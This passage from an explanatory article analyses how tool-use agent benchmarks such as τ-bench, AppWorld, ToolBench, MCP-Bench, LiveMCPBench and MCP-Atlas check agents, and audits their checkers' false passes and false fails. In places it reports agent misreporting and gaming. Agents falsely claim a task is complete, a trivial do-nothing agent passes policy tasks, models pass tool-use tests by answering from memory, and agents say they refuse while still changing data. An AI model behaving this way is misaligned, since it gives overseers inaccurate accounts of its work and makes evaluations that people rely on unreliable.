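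Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the official check distinguishes correct runs from incorrect ones. They altered the reference solutions of 146 airline and banking tasks (banking is a later addition to τ²-bench). Some changes were harmless, such as an extra look-up, and the checker never failed a run because of them. Others removed a step or changed an argument slightly, which should make the run fail. The checker caught every such error on 89 tasks. On another 33, it missed at least one and caught only 53% on average. The remaining 24 are airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing reaches the same final state.

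These results are good evidence that harmless look-ups don't cause correct runs to be marked as failures. They are weaker evidence that each task has only one correct outcome, because all the test runs were small variations on the reference solution and would not have revealed a second, quite different solution.

### AppWorld's unit tests

AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark by Trivedi and colleagues, uses a separate set of tests for each kind of task instead of comparing whole databases. *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld in its experiments, describes an agent that writes code to call functions in simplified versions of nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. The paper reports 750 tasks, based on 250 scenarios, with an average of 9.8 calls across 1.8 applications per task.

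After the agent finishes, the checker runs hand-written unit tests on the database, each a short program that checks one condition. The agent has to pass all of a task's tests. In one task that Abrich examined, several coworkers owe the user money for a work dinner, and the agent has to send a Venmo payment request to each one who hasn't paid. The tests check the agent's answer and which tables have changed. They also check that the agent hasn't edited or deleted any existing payment requests, and that each new request is for the amount its recipient owes.

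Two of these conditions are about side effects. The agent fails if it deletes an old payment request or changes an unrelated table, even if all the new requests are right. It can still read any data, because reading changes nothing.

To find gaps in the tests, Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks and planted errors in them. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, such as a missing final call or one wrong value. They also rejected all 43 runs that were correct for a nearly identical task, with one detail changed, such as the amount or the recipient. So the tests seem to check the required final state very well.

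The tests were less thorough about extra changes. Abrich repeated the last call that changed data in each of the 48 tasks. In 33 tasks, the repeat caused no extra write, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked. In the other 15, it caused an extra write, and the tests accepted six of these runs. Three of the six were versions of the work-dinner task, in which one coworker received the same request twice. The tests put the new requests into a lookup table with one entry per receiver, so the duplicate disappeared before the comparison. The other three were versions of a music-queue task, in which the agent added the same song twice.

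Abrich fixed both gaps by adding to each task a test that counts the new records. The new tests rejected all six faulty runs and still accepted the correct ones. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of count, and some AppWorld tasks already include one. Abrich wrote the planted errors after reading the tests, so six out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often AppWorld misses duplicates in general. But agents do make this mistake on their own. In the benchmark's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made an identical call twice. All 29 failed, at least nine of them on a test that required exactly one new request.

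### Comparing whole databases with testing selected conditions

The table shows which errors each check can detect. The τ²-bench column covers only its telecom tasks, because its retail and airline tasks use the same database comparison as τ-bench.

| Error | τ-bench | τ²-bench telecom | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The requested change is missing or wrong | yes | yes, if an assertion covers it | yes, in all 168 planted cases |
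| The agent also changes something else | yes, anywhere in the database | only if an assertion covers it | only if a test covers it |
| The agent leaves out a required fact | yes, if the exact string is missing | no | yes, if the task asks for an answer |
| The agent reads data it shouldn't | no | no | no |
| The agent skips a required confirmation | no | no | no |

τ-bench has the best coverage of the frame condition. A duplicate payment request would make the final database differ from the expected one, and the run would fail without anyone having to anticipate that error. Abrich suggests that a single comparison of this kind could replace AppWorld's separate tests for side effects. The difficulty is that some fields can differ between correct runs, such as timestamps, and that some tasks have several valid final states. With separate tests, an author can simply leave those details unchecked.

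A full comparison can work for more tasks than τ-bench's 165. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a target state in all 507 of its business tasks and reports the differences field by field. It also flags duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

The more selective method may not produce less accurate scores in practice. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, checked reported results against the evidence saved from each run. For AppWorld, the evidence supported the full reported score of 73.3%. For the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, it supported a score of about 71%, compared with the reported 77.0%. But Abrich notes that this audit didn't look for changes outside the task, some of which AppWorld's tests are known to miss.

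All three benchmarks also reduce the final state to a pass or a fail, which hides how bad a failure was. If one agent does nothing for Mei Davis and another exchanges her pet bed against her wishes, both get a reward of 0, although only the second leaves her with a problem to sort out. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) separates these cases by saving the whole database before and after each run. It counts a failed run as safe if the agent made no unauthorised changes and as damaging if it did. One category covers agents that say they are refusing a request but change the data anyway. A benchmark that already compares whole databases could add this with little extra work, and the results would be much more useful to a shop deciding whether to deploy an agent.

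Even a more detailed comparison of the database can't show whether the agent explained a refund properly or asked before acting. *One Success Isn't Reliability* therefore gives 30 of its 507 tasks an additional yes-or-no criterion, written in plain English, for the agent's final response.

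## Checking with a language model as judge

Most benchmarks with criteria in plain English, such as "the agent explained the refund", use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether the agent met them. In some, the judge only checks what a program can't, as with the natural-language assertions in τ²-bench. In others, it decides the whole score.

For example, a user in one of these benchmarks is planning a three-day camping trip to Yosemite and asks for the three best campgrounds with showers and drinking water, the drive times from San Jose and a weather forecast. The agent changes no database, so there is no final state to compare. Two good answers could recommend different campgrounds, and next week's correct answer will differ from today's. Checking against an annotated list of calls would run into trajectory lock-in.

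A programmer could write a custom checker for some open-ended tasks, but this takes time. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-Atlas* that the MCP server benchmarks that rely on such scripts all have fewer than 250 tasks. A judge can grade any number of tasks with the same prompt, but the reliability of its verdicts depends a lot on what the prompt asks.

### ToolBench's pass rate and win rate

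ToolBench is an early example of a benchmark that left the question very open. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, collected 16,464 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services, and had ChatGPT invent user requests for them. They considered it infeasible to annotate a fixed solution for each test request, because the services changed over time and a request could have endless valid solutions. Instead, they had ChatGPT grade the runs too, and called this evaluator ToolEval. (ToolAlpaca's test set, from the same year, also relies on a judge, GPT-4.)

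ToolEval reports a pass rate and a win rate. The pass rate is the share of requests that the agent completes within a limited budget. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the agent wins against a fixed baseline's run on the same request. If only one run passed, it wins automatically. If both passed or both failed, the judge picks the better one based on how complete and accurate the answer is and how many potentially useful functions the agent tried. The judge gives at least four verdicts each time, and the majority counts.

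The rules for a pass are generous. A run passes even if the agent tries all the functions, learns nothing useful and gives up, or if it refuses a request that none of the tools could help with. This is reasonable because an agent with broken tools can't do better than admit it, and an invented answer would be worse. But the pass rate then mixes solved tasks with abandoned ones, and a reader can't tell how many there are of each.

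Qin and colleagues compared ToolEval with human annotators, using 300 test requests for each method they examined. The judge agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons between two runs. Human experts often disagreed about which run was better, as some preferred a quick answer from a few calls and others an agent that cross-checked its information. No judge could agree with all of them, so 80.3% may be close to the practical limit for these comparisons.

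In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted to replace ToolBench's unreliable services, but they also found a serious problem with its scoring. In the version they examined, the judge first decided, separately for each run, whether a task was solvable. Any task it called unsolvable counted as a pass, whatever the agent answered.

In one test, GPT-3.5 attempted 200 tasks six times, three times with a single line of reasoning and three times with a search method that could back up and try another path. The search method had an average pass rate of 50.7%, and the simpler one 34.0%. But the judge marked about the same number of tasks as solved for the two methods, 20 and 18 on average. Most of the gap arose because the judge labeled about 60 tasks unsolvable in the search runs and only about 31 in the others, although the tasks were identical.

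To fix this, Guo and colleagues had three stronger models decide in advance which tasks were solvable. They kept 765 of the 1,100 tasks and calculated both rates on those alone, so an agent could no longer pass because the judge had written off the task. They also replaced the GPT-3.5 judge with GPT-4 and checked both against human labels:

| Question for the judge | Human-labelled examples | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
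| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the task solvable? | 100 | 65% | 80% |
| Does the answer solve it? | 50 | 68% | 74% |
| Which of two runs is better? | 50 | 56% | 78% |

GPT-4 was clearly better at comparing runs, where GPT-3.5 did little better than chance. Their scores for judging whether an answer solved the task differed by only three examples out of 50. GPT-3.5's 68% is well below the 87.1% that Qin and colleagues reported for a judge from the same model family. The two tests used different runs and asked slightly different questions, so a judge's agreement rate on one set of runs may not hold for another.

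### Judging the whole trajectory

Later benchmarks give the judge more information. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has 104 tasks, including the camping request, across 28 MCP servers with 250 tools. Each task has a precise version and a vague, conversational one. The agent gets only the vague version, while the judge, by default OpenAI's o4-mini, gets both, along with the agent's final answer, a summary of its trajectory, the list of tools and an analysis of which steps depend on which.

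The judge then gives six scores from 1 to 10, two for each of three areas:

- Task completion: whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether the tool responses support its answer.
- Tool use: whether the agent chose suitable tools, and whether it filled in their arguments correctly.
- Planning: whether the agent did dependent steps in the right order, and whether it avoided redundant calls and ran independent ones in parallel.

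Because the order of the criteria can affect a judge's scores, Wang and colleagues run the judge five times with the criteria shuffled and average the results. Human annotators rated their agreement with the judge at 1.43 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (fully agree), up from 1.24 without shuffling and averaging. These ratings may be somewhat high because the annotators were responding to scores the judge had already given. The test used 50 tasks on only two servers, one for web search and one for time.

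A program adds a fourth area by measuring how many of the agent's calls name an existing tool, fit its schema and run without an error. The overall score is the plain average of the four areas. The published results break down like this for the best and worst of the 20 models:

| Area | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid calls (checked by a program) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Task completion | 0.75 | 0.28 |
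| Tool use | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Planning | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.43 |

More than half of Llama's overall score of 0.43 comes from writing calls that run, so the score is a poor estimate of the share of tasks it completed. Task completion separates the two models much better than the overall score does.

The planning scores also bring back a mild form of trajectory lock-in, because an agent can lose points for working differently even if its answer is right. The model that generated the tasks also analyzes their dependencies. Wang and colleagues found that 14.0% of GPT-5's planning failures were missed chances to run calls in parallel, which can slow the agent but often didn't affect the result.

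*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that returns a single verdict, success or failure. Its 95 everyday tasks use 70 servers with 527 tools. The judge receives the task, the trajectory, the tool descriptions and a list of key points, which are subtasks or conditions that a successful run has to meet. For a request to summarise today's news and save it as a PDF, the key points might be finding today's news and creating the file. These key points stay valid even though the news changes every day.

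Their default judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with human annotators on 81% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, and on 79% when Claude Opus 4's runs are included. The published figures for Sonnet fit the following counts:

| | People: success | People: failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: success | 62 | 13 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 15 |

If these counts are right, the judge was too lenient overall, and human graders would have given Sonnet a success rate of about 71% instead of the reported 79%.

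In 45% of the disagreements between the judge and people on the two Claude models, the agent wrongly assumed that it had completed the task or had access to information it lacked, and the judge accepted this. So a judge that sees the whole trajectory can still accept an agent's false assumptions. Using more judges didn't help here either, as a vote among ten models agreed with people on 78% of Sonnet's runs, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 alone.

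### MCP-Atlas

MCP-Atlas, which Scale AI released with a collaborator at the National University of Singapore, narrows the judge's job much further. Bandi and colleagues split the correct answer to each task into short factual claims, and the judge checks separately whether the agent's final answer contains each one. It doesn't have to assess the agent's planning or decide whether the task was solvable.

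The benchmark has 1,000 tasks written and checked by people, on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. The servers include web search, maps, Notion, Slack, GitHub and financial data. Each task is a single message that doesn't name any tool, and 98.6% of the tasks need tools from at least two servers. The agent sees 6 to 37 tools (15.2 on average), about 11 of which are distractors. It can make up to 100 calls.

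Even with a language model as judge, each of these tasks took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work, partly because the writers also had to produce a reference trajectory to show that the task could be solved. Bandi and colleagues use this trajectory to check tasks and diagnose failures, but never to score a run.

#### A published example

In one task, a user is researching advertising. They want the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, and the start date and locality of their own campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent gets twelve tools, three of which it needs: one to search for papers and two to search the user's Notion workspace. The five claims are:

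1. The paper exists and has a particular title.
2. Its abstract has a particular text.
3. Three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%.
4. These campaigns started on three particular dates.
5. Their localities are national, international and international.

Scale AI shows two answers to this request. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in a knowledge graph, a distractor with no advertising data. Its answer covered two of the five claims and failed. GPT-5 queried the right database, identified the tie and covered all five claims.

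#### Scoring a task with four claims

The judge gives each claim a score of 1 if the answer covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers only part of it, and 0 if it doesn't cover it. For a task with m claims and scores s₁ to sₘ, coverage is the average:

coverage = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m.

The run passes if coverage is at least 0.75. The average task has 4.7 claims.

Scale AI describes a typical request in which the user wants to compare the share prices at which Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google first went public. The agent has to say which price was lowest and by what percentage it was below the highest. Suppose that the answer key has these four claims:

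1. Microsoft's price was $21.
2. Apple's price was $22, Amazon's was $18 and Google's was $85.
3. Amazon's price was the lowest.
4. Amazon's price was about 79% below Google's, which was the highest.

Here is how four possible answers would probably score:

| Agent's answer | Claim scores | Coverage | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything is right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | pass |
| The prices are right, but the percentage is wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | pass |
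| Google's price and the percentage are wrong | 1, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.63 | fail |
| "Amazon, 79% below Google", with no prices | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | fail |

The second agent passes despite getting the calculation wrong, and the fourth fails despite answering the main question. This happens because all claims count equally, whether they state the conclusion or a fact needed to reach it. The result also depends on how the author divided the answer into claims. If each company's price were a separate claim, the fourth agent's coverage would fall to 0.33.

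The pass mark is also stricter for some tasks. On a task with four claims, an agent can miss one entirely and still pass. On a task with three, it can lose only half the credit for one claim, and on a task with one, it needs full credit.

The instructions tell the judge to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, so that an agent doesn't fail over rounding. A judge that applied this rule literally would also accept an answer that swapped Microsoft's $21 and Apple's $22. But the instructions tell the judge to consider how much precision the subject needs, so a careful judge might catch the mistake.

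### Scores on MCP-Atlas

Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models and had three different judges grade every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the main judge, and its verdicts produced the official scores. They also recalculated these scores with other pass marks. Here are the pass rates of six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Gemini judge (official) | GPT-5.4 judge | Claude Opus 4.6 judge | Gemini judge, pass mark 0.50 | Gemini judge, pass mark 0.90 |
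| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | 82.2 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 89.5 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 90.6 | 61.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 88.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 90.2 | 56.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 55.8 | 27.1 |

Meta's Muse Spark had the highest official score, 82.2%. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Most models' ranks changed little or not at all, but Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third and fifth under the three judges. The judge that ranked it fifth was another Claude model, so that judge apparently wasn't favouring its own family. Bandi and colleagues sensibly attribute small differences near the top to uncertainty about the judge.

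The pass mark affects the results more than the choice of judge does. At 0.90, GPT-5.5 drops by 19 points and Muse Spark by 11. At 0.50, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes first and Muse Spark third, though only one point separates the top three. Muse Spark's lead therefore comes mostly from giving complete answers. The 0.90 column is probably the most useful for a user who needs every part of an answer to be right.

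Newer models have passed the paper's top score. In late October 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so their order isn't certain.

Scores from before April 2026 aren't comparable with these. That month, Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with the budget of 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, while an older part of the same page lists it at 62.3%.

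A score also depends on which half of the tasks it covers. Scale AI published 500 tasks with their claims and kept the other 500 private. All but one of the 20 models did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. Models might have seen the public tasks in training, or that half might be easier. Bandi and colleagues don't take the gap as evidence of contamination, but anyone who runs only the public tasks will probably get a somewhat higher score than the official one.

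### Why agents failed

A language model also diagnosed about 6,900 failed runs, choosing one main cause for each. It attributed 63.3% to problems with understanding the task or putting the answer together, which Bandi and colleagues call cognitive failures, and the other 36.7% to problems with the tool calls.

| Cognitive failures | Share of all failures | Tool-call failures | Share of all failures |
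| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | Called no tools | 10.5% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | Didn't recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Combined results wrongly | 12.0% | Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a tool response | 7.6% | Used wrong arguments | 6.9% |
| Other | 9.9% | | |

The share of failures classed as cognitive depends on how failures are grouped. An agent that stops too early has also failed to make a call it needed. If this category counted as a tool-call failure, the cognitive share would drop to 44.6%. In older figures on Scale AI's page, which group the causes differently, tool use accounts for about 48% to 69% of failures, depending on the model.

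Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 stopped too early in over 40% of their failures, compared with under 4% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The latter two more often collected the information but combined it wrongly, which accounted for 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures and 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's. A developer would need to fix different things in each pair. A checker that only compared tool calls could miss errors in combining information, because the calls may all be correct.

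### Whether scoring only the final answer is fair

Like a final-state check, scoring only the final answer is fair to agents that take an unusual route. It also gives little credit for confident claims of success. An agent that says it has found the campaign data gets no credit for saying so unless it reports the data.

But the judge isn't given the tool calls, so a pass doesn't by itself show that the answer came from the tools. The prices in the share-price question have been public for decades, and a strong model may well have memorized them all, in which case it could get full marks without making any calls. Hardly any model would need a tool to state that New York and Los Angeles are the two most populous cities in the United States, which is one of the claims in the public half of Scale AI's *MCP-Atlas* dataset.

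Bandi and colleagues try to prevent this by writing tasks that require external data. This works well in the advertising task because the campaigns exist only in a database that Scale AI set up for the benchmark. A model that answered from memory could get at most two of the five claims. Tasks that rely entirely on public sources such as Wikipedia are harder to protect, especially as models learn more facts in training.

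Models sometimes answer without using the tools, which was the main problem in 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures. The diagnosis covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often a model skipped the tools and passed. The harness already records every call, so it could easily report this. Researchers could also run each model without tools and drop the tasks it still passes. Both checks would still let agents choose how to solve a task.

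A correct answer from memory may be good enough for the user, who mostly wants the right facts, but it is a false pass on a test of tool use. Answering from memory would also cause errors on questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained.

The final answer also leaves out whatever else the agent did. If the agent deleted a campaign from the Notion database after reading the dates, it could still get credit for all five claims. τ-bench's comparison of whole databases would catch this change. Wrong statements can also go unpenalized, because the judge only checks for the facts on its list. An agent could add a made-up explanation of why the three campaigns did so well, and its coverage would still be 1.

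## How often the checkers give the wrong verdict

Any checker will get some runs wrong, and the effect on a benchmark's scores depends on the direction of the errors. LiveMCPBench's judge, for example, probably passed 13 of Claude Sonnet 4's 28 wrong runs (a false-pass rate of 46%) and failed 5 of its 67 right runs (a false-fail rate of 7%). On these counts, the judge was wrong about 18 of the 95 runs, but the score was only about 8 percentage points too high because the 5 false fails offset 5 of the 13 false passes.

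If an agent really completes a share p of the tasks, and the checker has a false-pass rate g and a false-fail rate f, then the agent's expected score is

score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

The measured gap between two agents is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g, if the checker's error rates are the same for both. At the rates above, an agent that completes 10 percentage points more of the tasks than another would score less than 5 points higher. Wrong verdicts can make agents look more alike than they are, even when the average score is about right.

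### Passing a task by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that ends every conversation immediately. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 7 of the 115 retail tasks (6%). A GPT-4o agent that tried to help the customers scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The empty agent passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Most of these tasks don't require the agent to tell the customer any particular fact, so an agent that does nothing passes them. It passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k (the chance that all of k attempts succeed) stays at 38% however large k is.

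A second trivial agent sent the customer all the data it could get. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because it also passed one airline task and about four retail tasks in which the required string was something like "4" or a piece of text from the database.

Zhu and colleagues describe these results as overestimating performance by 38% and 40%, but those figures are better read as upper limits because some of the passes are deserved. An agent that finds the booking, explains the rule and refuses the refund should pass, and one that issues the forbidden refund changes the database and correctly fails. The false passes go to agents that crash, give up early or refuse for the wrong reason. A model that often gives up will therefore get more false passes than one that usually tries something.

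The test is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues wrote for people who build or use benchmarks. They applied it to ten benchmarks, most of them for coding or computer use. Seven had flaws in how they judge results, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible tasks. The checklist's recommendations include reporting the score of a trivial agent and writing a program that solves every task. Both take little work compared with human review, and reporting a trivial agent's score would have exposed the problem in τ-bench before its release.

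### Wrong answer keys in the airline tasks

Many of the airline tasks also have errors in their ground truth. HAL, a Princeton University project that tests agents on a range of benchmarks, publishes two leaderboards for them. *τ-bench (airline, original)* uses all 50 tasks, 24 of which have known issues, while *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses only the 26 without known issues.

Some of the excluded tasks have wrong passenger details or values of the wrong type in the answer key. Others have ambiguous scripts, or involve past dates that make the requested change impossible. Still others have answer keys that contradict the policy, for example by requiring a flight cancellation that the policy forbids. These tasks fail agents that follow the policy and pass agents that break it.

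Each leaderboard lists 13 agents:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest accuracy | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Average accuracy | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Lowest accuracy | 21.3% | 32.1% |

If the same 13 agents were tested on both, as seems likely, they passed only about 25% of the excluded tasks on average. This suggests that the faulty tasks mostly caused false fails, though those tasks may also have been harder. The gap between the best and worst agents grew from 37.5 to 51 points, as the formula above predicts when a benchmark removes wrong verdicts.

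The clean set has only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost 4 points and small differences between agents mean little. Princeton University doesn't list being passable by doing nothing as a reason for excluding a task, so some of the 26 may still have this problem.

A second review came to nearly the same count. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of agents' runs and found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks: nine involved the policy, eight were ambiguous, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. On a corrected subset, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Faulty tasks lower pass^5 especially sharply, because an agent that passes one only by luck will rarely do so five times in a row. Several of the reviewers work at Princeton, so the two counts aren't fully independent.

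Yao and colleagues tested their benchmark extensively but still missed these errors. They did their most intensive testing on the retail tasks, running each one at least 40 times. This may help explain why the airline tasks had so many faults.

Sierra has since corrected many of them. According to its page for the software, *tau2 bench*, τ³-bench, released in March 2026, includes more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks. The fixes remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints and add missing instructions for what the customer should do if a request fails. Sierra based them on SABER, a 2025 analysis by Cuadron and colleagues that HAL's pages also cite. Airline scores from before and after the fixes measure different things, even though the tasks have the same names.

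### An audit of four benchmarks

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with human ones on four benchmarks. Three annotators read each complete trajectory, including the tool responses and state changes, and settled their differences by discussion. Reviewing the 496 runs took 89 hours, about 11 minutes per run.

| Benchmark | Checker | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Share |
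| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench retail | database comparison and assertions | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | judge, claim by claim | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | syntax tree and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | judge, whole trajectory | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

These shares combine false fails and false passes. Vaghasiya and colleagues report the two separately only for τ²-bench, where eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were false fails and three were false passes. The official score was therefore about 4.5 points lower than the annotators would have given.

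#### The $708 answer

One of the false fails involves a customer who wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, one for $402 and one for $306. The agent upgrades and cancels as requested, makes all five expected tool calls, leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer

$402 + $306 = $708.

The run fails because the agent's message doesn't contain the string "1628". According to Vaghasiya and colleagues, the expected total of $1,628 includes reservations that the customer had asked to cancel. A more flexible string check would not have helped, because the expected figure isn't the total the customer asked for.

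The paper lists this task under retail, but the task involves flights, so it must come from the airline set. The error is small, but it leaves some doubt about whether all 112 runs in the τ²-bench row are retail runs.

One of the three false passes is also open to question. A customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without returning anything. The run passes because the database is unchanged, as the task's writers expected. The annotators called this a failure, but the writers may have believed that the agent shouldn't make the return. If so, the disagreement is about the right outcome and doesn't show a fault in the check.

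#### BFCL's failed conversations

Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations, of which the official checker marked 25 as failed. In five of these, the model gave an empty response. In the other 20, the simulated system ended up in a different state from the expected one.

Some of the 20 were real failures in which the agent left out a required action. In others, the two states differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The checker also stops at the first turn that doesn't match, so it fails an agent that would have corrected its mistake one turn later. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many there were of each kind, so the true success rate on these 50 conversations is unknown.

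#### Running LiveMCPBench 23 times

LiveMCPBench had the most wrong verdicts, and its scores were also unstable. Over 23 complete runs of the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks). The average was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

For comparison, suppose that every task were a fresh coin toss with a 69.4% chance of success. The standard deviation would then be

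√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. If the agent reliably passed some tasks and reliably failed others, the scores would vary less than this. The observed variation is slightly larger, although an estimate from 23 runs is too rough to tell 5.4 from 4.7.

The agent itself behaves differently from run to run, so the judge doesn't cause all of the variation. But the software adds to it by having a model write a new list of key points for every task on each run. It falls back on human-written lists only if this step fails. One run may therefore apply stricter criteria than the next to the same behaviour. The default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the judge the benchmark's paper recommends. This may be one reason it agreed with people on only 69% of runs, compared with about 80% in Mo and colleagues' own test.

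Separating the two sources of variation would require grading the same saved trajectories many times, which Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do. Until someone does, a 5-point difference between two single runs on LiveMCPBench is very weak evidence that one model is better.

#### Limits of the audit

The audit tested only one agent on each benchmark, and a checker's errors depend on what the agent does. An agent that often reports success when it has failed will get more false passes from a lenient judge than one that reports its failures. The error rates could therefore differ between benchmarks partly because the tasks and agents differ.

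The choice of runs is another problem. The 95 LiveMCPBench runs cover the whole benchmark, and 112 is close to the full set of retail tasks. But the 200 BFCL runs and 89 MCP-Atlas runs cover only small parts of their benchmarks, and Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. At one point they write that annotators inspected each "flagged instance". If they flagged runs because the verdicts looked suspicious, 18.5% is too high an estimate for all runs.

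They also propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they had an interest in finding faults in the others. It first checks facts with a program, then uses a judge only for qualities such as the clarity of a message. The judge can't overturn a fail from the program. On 70 tasks and six models, its verdicts matched the annotators' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and in the other 19 it failed runs that the annotators had passed. This is a good result, but the people who built the benchmark also evaluated it. They note that it can't be ranked directly against the four benchmarks they audited, because the tasks and models were different.

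### Testing checkers with runs of known quality

Human review finds only the checker errors that the tested agents trigger. Researchers can also construct runs whose correct verdict they know in advance and give them to the checker. Zhang and colleagues did this in November 2026 with empty runs and altered versions of τ²-bench's reference solutions.

On 33 of the 146 tasks, the official checker passed some runs that had one step missing or one argument changed. It also gave full marks to an empty run on 23 of the 24 airline tasks that need no change to the database. If the airline set still has 50 tasks, an agent that does nothing would now score 46% on it, more than in the original τ-bench.

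The banking tasks first appeared in τ³-bench, so Zhang and colleagues must have tested a version that already had Sierra's fixes. Those fixes evidently corrected many individual answer keys but did not solve the problem of empty runs.

Zhang and colleagues found no false fails on τ²-bench, while false fails made up most of the errors in the July audit. The results differ because Zhang and colleagues used runs derived from the reference solution, which can't reveal that the solution itself is wrong. If the key wrongly requires "1628", a constructed run that contains "1628" passes, and the test counts that verdict as correct. The July audit used human reviewers, who can catch such an error but are less likely to come across a near-miss that only a weaker agent would produce.

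One banking task suggests that a final-state check can cover rules it usually misses if the database records the steps those rules require. In the task, the agent must verify a customer's identity before answering her question about a rebate on her card fee. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and deleted the call that logs the verification, but left in the conversation about her date of birth and address. The official checker marked the altered run as a failure because the bank's database keeps a record of verifications. The shop in τ-bench has no such record, so an agent there can skip the identity check unnoticed.

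#### The MCP-Atlas judge

The same method works for a judge. Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas judge constructed answers to 500 tasks:

| Answer | Correct verdict | Tasks with a wrong verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claims from the answer key, word for word | every claim covered | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase of the claims | pass | 47 |
| Numbers changed by 4% | pass | 100 |
| Numbers changed by 6% | fail | 40 |

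When the judge graded identical input twice, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks (14%).

The third row probably exaggerates the problem, because the judge's 5% tolerance depends on how much precision the subject needs. For example, changing the year 2024 by 4% gives 1943, which the judge should reject. The rejected paraphrases are more serious, because agents rarely phrase their answers exactly like the answer key. If the judge rejects 9% of correct paraphrases, an agent that answers every question correctly in its own words would score only about 91%.

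Zhang and colleagues point out that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge than constructed ones. They examined two further benchmarks whose checkers are programs and found mostly false passes. In one of these, Agents' Last Exam, 158 suspected faults remained after a review, of which 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Most of the others involved missing checks, crashes or inconsistent results. Language models did much of the searching and reviewing, so these counts are less certain than the results from runs that Zhang and colleagues executed.

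#### Checkers written by models

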